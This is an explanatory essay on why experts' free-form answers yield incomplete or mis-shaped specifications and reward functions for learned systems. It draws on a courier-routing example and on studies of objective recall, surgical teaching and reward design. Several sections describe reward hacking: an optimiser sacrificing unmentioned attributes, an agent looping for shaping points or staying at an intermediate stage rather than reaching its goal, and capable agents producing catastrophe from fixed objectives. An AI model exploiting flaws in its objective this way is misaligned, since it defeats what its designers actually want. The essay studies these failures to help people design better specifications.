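# Why open-ended questions to experts give unreliable specifications for learned systems

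## What is an expert asked to specify, and in what ways can the answer be wrong?

A learned system is a computer program that acquires its behaviour through training, from examples or by trial and error, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, programs that read X-rays and robots that sort parcels can all be learned systems. To train one, somebody has to state what it should achieve, precisely enough for a computer to train or test it against that statement, which is called a specification. The people who know what good work looks like in a field, such as radiologists or delivery dispatchers, seldom build these systems themselves, so the builders ask them. The obvious way is to ask an open-ended question, such as "What matters when you choose a route?", which the expert answers in their own words, with no list of options and no cases to look at. The builders draw on the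 answer to write the specification, so a mistake in the answer can affect what the system learns to do.

### What people have to supply

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, shows most clearly what people are asked to specify. A program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after every step. Training shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever brings the largest total reward. Researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions available to the agent, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which sets the reward for each step. A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, from start to finish. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything on which the next state and the reward depend, so a factor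 left out of the state cannot influence the reward.

Most research on reinforcement learning starts with a decision process that is already defined. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that a business must construct one before any learning can begin. The paper reports no experiment, but it describes several ways the construction can go wrong. Learning is slow if the set of actions is too large, and the best behaviour is ruled out if the set is too small. Actions that are too fine-grained make the agent learn things that a person could have told it. The reward function has to let the agent learn quickly and still match the real-world measure that the business cares about. Taylor leaves open how to find the "Goldilocks Zone", a formulation with only as much detail as the task needs, but suggests that better ways of drawing knowledge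 out of people would help domain experts contribute to it.

Some parts of a specification can come from data. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explains that a program can learn how an environment changes by recording which events follow which, and that these dynamics are often stable across a field of application. Rewards vary much more because they reflect the goals of particular users, and nobody can observe a reward function directly outside a few special settings. The reward is therefore the part that depends most on questioning.

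People need not write a reward function as a formula. They can make preference comparisons, judging which of two trajectories is better, and let a program infer the reward function. They can also name a goal, which is a condition the outcome has to meet. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, ran a user study of goals and rewards with people who are not AI experts. They examined participants' ability to direct a system towards a wanted behaviour and to predict what behaviour a given specification would produce. Someone can be very good at a task without being able to do either of these things.

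### Who answers, and to what kind of question

It helps to distinguish domain experts from reward designers. A domain expert is skilled in the task and may know nothing about machine learning. A reward designer turns a goal into a reward function and is usually a machine-learning practitioner. Taylor makes a finer division, into business staff, subject matter experts, software operations staff, laypeople and machine-learning developers, and matches the kind of help to the person. For example, a pilot can demonstrate flying, while a layperson can give approval or choose between trajectories. A reward function can be wrong because a dispatcher described the job incorrectly or because the designer encoded a correct description badly. Experiments on reward designers mainly provide evidence about the encoding, and little about what an expert would have told them.

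The other distinction is between open-ended questions and structured elicitation, which supplies categories, cases or comparisons and follows a set procedure. Structured elicitation has long been used to build expert systems, which are programs that reason from stored facts and rules. Engineers built many of them in the 1980s and 1990s. *BC Protocol* (2026) lists the classical methods of that period: interviews with a preset framework of questions, thinking aloud while doing the task, and the critical decision method, in which an expert reconstructs the reasoning behind a past high-pressure judgement. All three were meant to produce if-then rules.

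Open questions have practical advantages. According to *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (2018), an interviewer needs no knowledge of the field to run an unstructured interview, and can proceed freely and uncover whatever the expert can recall. A structured interview tends to be shorter but takes more preparation. Some early evidence suggests that the preparation is worthwhile. *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (2024) summarises an experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru on capital budgeting decisions, in which a structured interview drew out more criteria and more rules than an unstructured one. The additional criteria are useful only if the decisions depend on them.

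Open questions rest on the assumption that the respondent has an answer to whatever the questioner can ask, which Fischhoff (1983), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment*, thought unsafe. Questioners need something to work with and find it hard to accept "no answer", and survey researchers have long known that people will offer opinions even on issues that do not exist. Experts may also have the knowledge, but in a different form from the one requested. Fischhoff suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that many experts deal with their subject one case at a time, whereas the questioner wants a summary. A dispatcher, for example, may have chosen thousands of routes without ever having to say what a toll is worth in minutes. Fischhoff also warned that a set of structured questions can produce consistent answers merely because it has imposed one perspective consistently.

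Kerrigan, Hullman and Bertini (2021) examine how machine-learning projects questioned experts in practice in *A Survey of Domain Knowledge Elicitation in Applied Machine Learning*. They read 28 papers published between 1995 and 2020 and split them into 73 "elicitation paths", each a distinct combination of what the researchers wanted to know, how they asked and what they did with the answer. They coded the prompt and the response separately, which is useful because a carefully scripted question can still leave the answer open-ended. The prompts were not well defined in 41% of the paths, and the response had no set format in 36%. The papers did not describe the means of elicitation for 33% of the paths, and did not mention checking the expert's answer for 75%. Only five of the 28 papers mentioned possible cognitive bias in the experts.

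Researchers questioned experts most loosely at the start of a specification. In nine paths, they asked for background knowledge about the task and the experts' current practice in order to specify the problem. All nine used ill-defined prompts and free-form answers, none allowed for unreliable answers, and seven had no validation. But researchers always constrained the format when they wanted labels for individual cases. They asked whether a feature (an input that a program computes) was relevant in ten paths, and how much weight it carried in only one.

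These figures cover only what papers report, and some interviews may have been more careful than the papers' descriptions of them. Kerrigan and his colleagues aimed for a representative sample, not a complete one, and much of their material concerns labels and Bayesian networks (probability models of how variables depend on one another) rather than reward functions. Still, more recent work does not suggest that the problem has gone away. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a project built on a large language model, the domain experts wanted more guidance and more chance to reflect. They also found it repetitive to produce dialogues in a simulator, and some kept themselves interested by picking the more challenging scenarios, which could leave routine cases under-represented. Meanwhile, language models have begun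 to do part of the reward designer's job. *A-LAMP* (2025) describes a system that turns a free-form task description into a decision process and then a trained agent, so an expert's open-ended answer can be used as input more or less unchanged.

### Four ways for a specification to be wrong

An invented example makes the possible errors easier to separate. A courier firm wants a program to choose delivery routes, and the dispatcher's true evaluation of a route, which nobody has yet written down, is this cost:

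cost = minutes + 2 × dollars of tolls + 10 × hard brakings, + 20 if the trip takes over 35 minutes

Lower is better. There are three routes to choose from.

| Route | Minutes | Tolls | Hard brakings | Turns | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | $6 | 0 | 12 | 42 |
| B | 38 | $0 | 0 | 4 | 58 |
| C | 28 | $0 | 3 | 8 | 58 |

Route A has the lowest total, 30 + 12 = 42. Routes B and C both total 58, since B takes 38 minutes and incurs the late penalty of 20, and C's total includes 30 for three hard brakings. The number of turns doesn't affect the total. To turn this into a reward function, a designer reverses the sign and applies each penalty as it occurs during the trip: minus 1 for each minute, minus 2 for each dollar at the toll booth, minus 10 for each hard braking, and minus 20 when the trip passes 35 minutes. The late penalty works only if the state includes the elapsed time.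 If the dispatcher never mentions the deadline, the designer may leave out both the penalty and the elapsed time.

In general, let the true evaluation be a function f of a set of inputs S. An input belongs to S if changing it, with everything else held fixed, can change the evaluation. Let the stated evaluation be a function g of a set of inputs T. Then:

- g has too few inputs if S contains an input that is missing from T;
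- g has too many inputs if T contains an input that is not in S;
- g has too simple a form if f treats their shared inputs in some way that g lacks, such as a threshold, a curve, or an interaction, in which the weight of one input depends on the value of another;
- g has too complex a form if g has a threshold, curve or interaction among the shared inputs that f lacks.

The first two definitions concern which inputs matter, and the last two concern how those inputs combine. The restriction to shared inputs keeps the counts separate, because omitting an input also removes any thresholds it had.

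The list does not cover wrong weights. If the dispatcher names every input and the deadline but gives each hard braking 4 points instead of 10, the stated total for route C falls to 40, so the program picks it over A. Omission is the limiting case, where the dispatcher in effect gives zero weight to an input that matters. Including an irrelevant input is the reverse error, since its true weight is zero.

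Each of the four errors can change the choice of route. Regret, in the last column, is how much higher the chosen route's true cost is than the best route's.

| Stated cost | A | B | C | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42 | 58 | 58 | A | 0 |
| Hard brakings left out (too few inputs) | 42 | 58 | 28 | C | 16 |
| 3 points added per turn (too many inputs) | 78 | 70 | 82 | B | 16 |
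| Late penalty left out (too simple a form) | 42 | 38 | 58 | B | 16 |
| 20 points added if tolls exceed $5 (too complex a form) | 62 | 58 | 58 | B or C | 16 |

An error in the specification may do no harm until the available routes change. With 1 point per turn instead of 3, the costs are 54, 62 and 66, and the program still picks A. If the dispatcher forgets tolls, the costs are 30, 58 and 58, and the program again picks A. Suppose a new bridge then opens a fourth route that takes 25 minutes, with a $20 toll and no hard braking. Its true cost is 65, but without tolls it appears to cost 25, so the program picks it and the regret is 23.

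Errors can also cancel out. If the expert omits both the tolls and the late penalty, the stated costs are 30, 38 and 58, and the program makes the right choice. Adding the tolls back improves the specification by any reasonable standard, but the program then switches to B. A good decision is therefore weak evidence of a good specification, and fixing one error can expose another.

The definitions also determine what evidence would prove each kind of error. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) considers an agent that does not know at the outset every variable on which its reward depends and can ask an expert for help. When two trials had different rewards even though all the variables in the agent's question had the same values, the modelled expert first names a missing variable that differed between them. Similarly, if two trips match on every input in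 the dispatcher's statement but the dispatcher reliably judges one of them better, the statement has left out an input. A single pair is not enough to show that an input is superfluous, because somebody has to vary that input alone across many cases and find that the evaluation never changes.

Real answers often combine several errors. A dispatcher who says "keep it quick and avoid turns" has left out tolls and hard brakings, added an irrelevant input and dropped the deadline. *U-Define* (2026) reports similar problems in a study of a tool through which people give planning constraints to a language model. Six experts tried the tool on planning tasks of their own, and all six struggled to collect and enter the many hard constraints (rules that a plan must never break) that their work required. General users in an earlier part of the study had less difficulty with this. The experts had followed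 their rules so often that they did so on "autopilot" and could not recall every one offhand. Four of the six also simplified their tasks and constraints, partly because time was short and the tool lacked background knowledge of their fields. The simplification therefore does not show that they misunderstood their own work, but it still meant that the planner received an incomplete description of the task.

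## Why do experts leave out inputs that matter?

The planning experts who worked on "autopilot" could not recall every rule they followed. Psychologists explain such omissions in two main ways. Recall depends on cues, so people list what the question brings to mind and tend not to notice what is missing. Practice also makes a skill automatic, so experts carry out some steps and decisions without being aware of them. A reminder should bring back something an expert forgot to say, but it may not help with knowledge that the expert can no longer put into words.

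### Listing objectives from memory

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured how many of their own objectives people can list unaided. MBA students thinking about their own education and careers first wrote down every objective that was relevant to a decision. Then they read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. A ticked item with no match was an objective they recognised but had not listed.

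The table gives averages per person.

| Participants | Decision | Ticked as relevant | Listed unaided | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 full-time MBA students | Which MBA programme to choose (already decided) | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 70 executive MBA students | Which MBA programme to choose (already decided) | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 28 first-year MBA students | Which summer internship to take (still open) | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

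In each study, participants left out slightly more than half of what they later called relevant. The internship group had a week to think, with a reminder partway through, but did no better.

Many of the missing objectives were important. The executive students ranked their top ten a week after making their lists, when they were less likely to remember which items were their own. Of these students, 35% had not listed the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. Among the full-time students, who ranked the items immediately, the figures were 10% and 71%. The internship group rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had only recognised.

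Laziness does not seem to explain the result. If it did, the people who listed the fewest objectives should have recognised the most new ones, but Bond and his colleagues found no such relationship. A more serious worry is that people may tick anything that sounds sensible, because ticking a box is easy. The researchers added an invented objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9, so the students did not rate everything highly. But the item was not on the master list, so its score does not test how freely they ticked.

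The master lists also contained overlapping items. The internship list included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and a student might want the first only for the sake of the second. Bond and colleagues chose not to separate means from ends. An objective that matters only as a means to another is not a separate input in the sense used here, because changing it with everything else held fixed would not change the evaluation. "Half" is therefore probably too high an estimate of the missing inputs. However, the students were generous in matching their own lists to the master list, which would lower the estimate. One counted a wish for multicultural coworkers as a match for meeting senior managers.

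These participants were students describing their own wishes, not domain experts describing a task for a machine. The paper reports the same pattern in the case closest to professional practice, a study at the disc drive maker Seagate, where Keeney drew up the firm's objectives from the separate views of 12 executives.

In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) attributed the omissions to people not thinking broadly enough about the range of objectives, and not thinking deeply enough within the range they do consider. A dispatcher focused on deadlines might name minutes and lateness but omit tolls. Another might think of safety but say only "careful driving", which gives the designer no reason to count hard brakings.

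### Failing to notice a gap

Showing an expert the list of inputs and asking whether anything is missing may not catch omissions. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to estimate the likelihood of various reasons a car might fail to start. The reasons were laid out in a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Some people saw a tree with branches removed. Anyone who noticed the gap should have assigned more of the failures to causes not shown, but people were largely insensitive to what was missing. This was true of experienced garage mechanics as well as college students.

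Because this experiment tested mechanics, it is better evidence about domain experts than the MBA studies are. However, the mechanics were judging a diagram that somebody else had drawn, and a tidy diagram may give the impression that nothing is missing. The results therefore apply more to checking a list than to writing one. An expert reviewing a designer's draft specification is in much the same position.

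Fischhoff later suggested that experts tend to overlook whatever a model does not show them, and that settling on one view of a system makes it harder to think of alternatives. He said further research was needed to confirm this. If he is right, an expert's assurance that a list is complete is only weak evidence that it is.

Sometimes people discover a missing input only when something goes wrong. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* gives an invented example of an agent that grows barley, chooses the grain and fertiliser, and evaluates the harvest by its yield and protein. One year a fungus that the agent has no concept of deforms the crop. Only after a neighbouring farmer explains the cause can the agent add fungus to its reward function and fungicide to its possible actions. The paper's simulations assume an adviser who knows the whole decision problem, but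 the cases of the students and mechanics suggest that real advisers may miss parts of it too.

### Steps that experts no longer notice

Some of the evidence that automatic skill leads to omissions comes from surgery, where senior surgeons teach by describing what they do. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, to junior doctors who only watched. The surgeons were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they described the procedure again from memory and tried to add anything they had left out.

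An analyst then went through the videos with each surgeon in a cognitive task analysis, a series of structured interviews about the decisions behind a performance. From these interviews the researchers compiled a checklist of 26 essential steps and another of critical decisions (14 in the text, 16 in the appendix). In the teaching sessions, the surgeons had mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps, explained how to perform 26% to 50%, and described 25% to 43% of the decisions. The decisions on the checklist included how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure.

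Sullivan and her colleagues attribute these omissions to how knowledge changes as people gain expertise. A beginner consciously recalls facts about the task and works through them deliberately. Over years of practice, these facts become procedural knowledge, which the expert applies faster and without awareness, and the expert loses access to the separate steps.

The sample was only three surgeons, and the checklists came from interviews that a single analyst conducted with the same three. A later experiment partly addressed these weaknesses. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck, and three other surgeons supplied the standard for comparison. On average, the teachers left out 51% of 27 actions, 71% of 14 items of clinical knowledge and 73%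 of five decisions. When the researchers interviewed them, they described 44% of all 46 items unprompted and 66% with prompting.

If the surgeons could describe a step once an interviewer asked the right question, they still had access to it and had only needed a cue. Automatic skill more plausibly explains the one-third of steps that stayed missing even with prompts. But those steps may also be missing because the teachers performed the operation somewhat differently from the surgeons who set the standard. Neither experiment can separate these possibilities.

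A much broader claim circulates in this field, that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. It appears in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, Yates, Feldon and Clark's description of a training course. The cricothyrotomy figure is close to 70%, but it rests on three people and five decisions, or 15 chances to leave something out. The studies are also not independent, because Clark and Sullivan worked on both the colonoscopy study and *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), which compared three ways of capturing surgeons' descriptions of how to insert a shunt in the femoral artery. It is reasonable to conclude that skilled surgeons leave out a great deal, but there is much less support for a 70% rate among experts in general.

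The surgeons were describing how to perform a procedure, whereas a reward function evaluates how well it went, so it also matters what kind of detail they left out. A program that learns by trial and error can work out how to get past a bend, so a missing step may only lengthen training. But it won't learn that pushing too hard is bad if the reward function doesn't account for harm. An omitted decision is therefore usually more worrying in a specification than an omitted action, because the decision often depends on an input that the evaluation should contain. A dispatcher who has steered drivers away from a rough road for 20 years may no longer notice doing it, and so may never mention hard braking.

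### How optimisation enlarges the error

In the courier example, leaving out hard braking led the program to pick route C (stated cost 28, true cost 58) over route A (true cost 42), for a regret of 16.

If the program can only choose among the three routes, the regret gets no larger than this. Suppose it can also control how the van is driven on route C, and each hard braking beyond the third saves two minutes. With eight hard brakings, the trip takes 18 minutes, so the stated cost falls from 28 to 18. But the true cost rises from 58 to 18 + 80 = 98, and the regret is now 56. The regret is larger even though the specification is no worse, because the program has more ways to exploit what the specification leaves out.

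Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as speed and smoothness of driving, each defined so that more is better. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The person values L attributes, and their utility U increases whenever any one of them increases and the rest stay the same.
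- The attributes share limited resources. A state s of the world is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that increases with every attribute.
- The stated objective, called the proxy, increases with every attribute it mentions, but it mentions only J of them, with J less than L.
- Each attribute has a lower bound, and the program goes on improving the proxy until it reaches or approaches the highest feasible value.

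If the program reaches a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound. Suppose one of them were still above its lower bound. The program could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, fully optimising any incomplete proxy leaves the person with utility no higher than u, where u is any chosen level, however low. This holds whichever attributes the person names and whatever weights they give them. The first condition is that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The second is that the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.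 Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the second condition when utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms and every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented starting point where diversity and well-being are both high.

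| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Full optimisation | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement are low and improving them is worth the sacrifice. True utility peaks at 20 and then declines, while the proxy keeps rising.

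The theorem's unlimited losses depend on its assumptions. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, so the loss is modest. A courier firm choosing from a fixed set of routes can do no worse than the worst of them. The error still has the same direction in such cases, because the stated objective favours trading an unmentioned attribute for a mentioned one wherever the program can.

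### When an omission does little harm

One reply is that the missing input is often correlated with a stated one. On the firm's usual streets, most hard braking might happen in heavy traffic, so rough trips would also be slow. A program that minimised travel time would then reduce hard braking too, and it would not matter that the dispatcher hadn't mentioned it.

The reply holds only if the link between roughness and slowness also holds for the routes the program finds. That link describes routes that drivers have chosen in the past, but Route C is fast and rough, and a program that minimizes minutes will find it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, no such link can protect an attribute, because lowering one attribute always leaves the state feasible. If physics or geography ties two inputs together, that assumption fails and the stated input can stand in for the missing one, provided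 its weight is right. If fuel use were strictly proportional to minutes, a dispatcher who left out fuel would need to give minutes a larger weight, or the program would accept too many extra minutes to avoid tolls.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of how easily an intermediate stage that normally leads to a final goal can stop leading there. The stated reward for reaching the goal is a large number M, and the agent can collect an average of M/20 by remaining at the intermediate stage. After reaching the goal, it would have to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it could earn M again. The agent therefore gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate stage and never reaching the goal, even though the stated reward includes the goal and assigns it by far the larger number.

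Another reply is that omissions are harmless when optimisation is weak. The recommendation example partly supports this, because a program that stopped anywhere between the first row and the third would leave the designer better off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general version for efficient programs, which sacrifice an unmentioned attribute only when doing so improves the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. The gains continue if the person keeps updating the proxy and the program changes the world slowly enough between updates.

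This guarantee depends on which attributes are missing. At the start of the recommendation example, a unit of resources allocated to revenue or engagement adds seven times as much utility as one allocated to diversity or well-being. If the designer had named diversity and well-being instead, true utility would have fallen from the first small step, never risen above 16, and ended at 14.1. Weak optimisation therefore protects against leaving out the inputs that matter least at the moment. The executive students' importance rankings are a different measure, but 35% of the students failed to list the objective they ranked first, so it is risky to assume that experts omit only minor things.

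Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider another safeguard, in which the program keeps every unmentioned attribute at its present level. If the proxy is suitable, any gain in it is then a gain in true utility. They concede that this is hard when the unmentioned attributes are many and unknown, although methods such as inverse reward design try to make a program cautious about features its designer did not consider.

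Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine objectives that score only outcomes and are wrong in any way, including by omission. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the value of a policy chosen in complete ignorance, which is useless but benign, and the much lower value of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary objective. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective produces a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results. They add that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a program exploits a flaw in its objective, have been benign, and that designers could typically fix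 the objective.

Weak optimisation can therefore make an incomplete specification useful, but that protection can disappear when the program improves. A courier firm might leave hard braking out of its specification for years without trouble because its planner considers only a few familiar routes. If the firm then installs a better planner and keeps the same specification, the omission can start to affect which routes the planner chooses.

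## How do experts make the task simpler than it is?

An expert who remembers every input can still describe the task as simpler than it is. A dispatcher might give one convenient figure, such as travel time, instead of the whole goal. They might name the right inputs but forget the deadline. Or they might rate each moment of a trip on its own, although the program will maximise the total over the trip. Most of the evidence on these mistakes comes from reward designers, students and lay volunteers, and very little from domain experts.

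### One convenient measure in place of the goal

Suppose the dispatcher says "just get there fast" and the designer makes minutes the whole specification. The stated costs of routes A, B and C are then 30, 38 and 28, so the program picks C and the regret is 16. This specification has too few inputs, as defined earlier, but not because the dispatcher forgot one. The dispatcher may know that tolls matter and choose minutes because every van already records them.

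When a program learns to predict a substitute for the outcome of interest, practitioners call the substitute a proxy target. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2025) summarises several cases. One team wanted to predict whether a car dealer would approve a financing request, but could not get all the dealers' decisions and used credit scores instead. Another team built a tool to help screen reports of child maltreatment. It predicted whether a child would enter foster care, or whether someone would report the family again after the first report was screened out. Child welfare workers objected that severe maltreatment had happened long before either outcome, and that their priority was to spot immediate danger.

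Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment on how people choose a proxy. Twenty students with some training in machine learning had to define what it means for COVID-19 to have harmed a student's academic performance, or their social and emotional life. They could combine any of 52 items from a survey of students. In one condition, they picked items by meaning and then saw how accurately a model could predict the resulting measure. In the other, the software suggested changes to the measure, ranked by accuracy, and the students decided which were relevant. Each student completed each condition once.

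When accuracy came first, the final measures were easier to predict (0.77 against 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1) but covered 45% of the relevant topics rather than 57%. Relevance also fell on three other metrics, though none of those drops was statistically significant. The students still found it easier to reach a measure they were satisfied with. Guo and colleagues suggest that people lean towards accuracy because it comes as a number, while relevance takes judgement.

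These were short sessions with students, and the relevance scores came from the students' own ratings. The students did know student life first-hand, which is why the researchers chose the topic. Even when the students chose by meaning, their measures left out more than 40% of the relevant topics, so the appeal of a good accuracy score is only part of the explanation.

### Missing thresholds and interactions

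In the courier example, a dispatcher named every input but left out the 35-minute deadline. Route B arrives three minutes late, but the program counted those minutes the same as any others, so it picked route B (stated cost 38), with a regret of 16.

The designer might notice the late deliveries and raise the weight on minutes. Any weight between 1.5 and 9 points per minute gives A the lowest cost of the three routes. But this causes errors elsewhere, because it raises the penalty for every minute when the dispatcher only minds trips that run past 35 minutes. Suppose the choice is between a 20-minute route with a $9 toll and a free 30-minute route, neither with any hard braking. Both meet the deadline, and their true costs are 38 and 30. At 2 points per minute, the stated costs become 58 and 60, so the program chooses the toll route, for a regret of 8.

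Interactions cause trouble for a similar reason. Designers commonly build a reward function as a weighted sum, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a sum can be the wrong form. For example, a drive might succeed only if the car reaches its destination without a collision, while the reward function gives *a* points for arriving and *b* points for avoiding a collision. Arriving after a collision is a failure and should score 0, so *a* has to be 0. Staying parked is also a failure, so *b* has to be 0. A successful drive then scores 0 too, so no choice of weights rewards only successful drives.

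Knox and his colleagues find a related problem in rewarding a car for the fraction of its route it covers. A car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips but never starts the rest both average 0.5, yet the researchers would much rather use the second. The value of a partial trip also depends on why the passenger is making it, since someone who urgently needs medicine from a drug store loses more than someone who wants a snack.

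This argument concerns reward functions and does not show that experts forget thresholds when asked an open question. Some evidence about designers comes from Knox and colleagues, who asked eight teams how they had designed their published reward functions for driving. All eight had started from a weighted sum. Some domain experts who tried U-Define simplified their constraints, but partly because they lacked time.

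### Judging steps when the system maximises a total

A designer wants a van to deliver a parcel to a customer four blocks away. Getting closer is good, so the designer gives 1 point for each block driven towards the customer and 10 points for the delivery. Driving straight there earns 14 points. Each time the van drives one block away and back, it earns an extra point for the return, so a trip with ten of these detours earns 24. With no time limit, the highest-scoring behaviour is to keep looping and never deliver the parcel.

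Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show a simple version of this problem on a grid and fix it by giving −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. The total is then the negative of the time taken, so a detour can only lower it. Another fix is to subtract a point for each block driven in the wrong direction, so that every loop adds up to zero. This is a simple case of potential-based reward shaping. Reward shaping adds rewards to help a program learn faster, and the potential-based kind bases them only on changes in some measure of the state, such as distance to the customer.

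Rewarding intermediate stages is not always a mistake. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) compares two reward functions built on the same subgoals. The hand-crafted one led to suboptimal behaviour because of "reward bugs", but the one computed by an algorithm did not.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched people make this kind of error. Their 30 participants had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research: 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry.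 Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

The researchers then computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward function and checked whether it did as well as the best behaviour under the true aim. Five of the 30 functions failed this test when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 16 (53%) failed when they were in opposite corners.

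Participants thought aloud as they worked, and 83% ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best behaviour under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever. As a rough calculation, take the smaller of the two grids, where the food can be nine steps from the water. Even on a lucky trip, the agent earns about 2.7 points walking to the food and about 10 while eating until thirst returns, then loses 9 walking back. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns up to 0.3 per step, and on most trips the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food.

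Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and Booth and colleagues consider this neglect the main cause of the invalid functions. Ranking the conditions does not always lead to a function that fails, though. About 25 people ranked them and only 16 functions failed in the hardest layout, so at least nine of those people must have submitted a function that worked there.

The participants were reward designers, mostly students, who knew exactly what the agent was supposed to achieve, so the study tested only how they encoded a goal. But Booth and colleagues cite earlier work by Knox and Stone, who found that non-experts are similarly short-sighted when they train an agent by giving it feedback. An interviewer who asks a dispatcher to score individual moments of a trip probably invites the same mistake.

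### Why trial and error misses the mistake

Designers usually test a reward function by training an agent with it and adjusting the numbers until the behaviour looks right. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward function this way. But the behaviour depends on the training method as well as the reward function.

Booth and colleagues measured how much the ranking of reward functions depends on the learning algorithm, using 5,196 reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty task. They trained agents with each function, ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. The correlations between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One function kept agents fed for about 94,000 steps when the algorithm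 gave little weight to distant rewards, but only about 13,000 when it gave them more. In a smaller test with 107 functions and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

The participants also overfit their reward functions. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly low bar for overfitting, since the submitted function only had to do worse with one algorithm. Still, good behaviour in one training run appears to be weak evidence that the reward function is right.

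Published reward functions contain errors that simple arithmetic would have revealed. Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and examined ten closely, for the journal version of *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023). At least 13 of the 19 rewarded the car for following rules of thumb, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

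The reviewers then compared two imaginary trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher total. In the slides' example, four steps of progress at +1 each and a crash at −1 add up to +3, while the parked car gets 0.

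The other two functions put the trips in the right order, so the reviewers asked how much crash risk each function would accept before it preferred not to drive at all. If *p* is the chance of a successful trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

*p* × (total for success) + (1 − *p*) × (total for crash) = total for staying parked.

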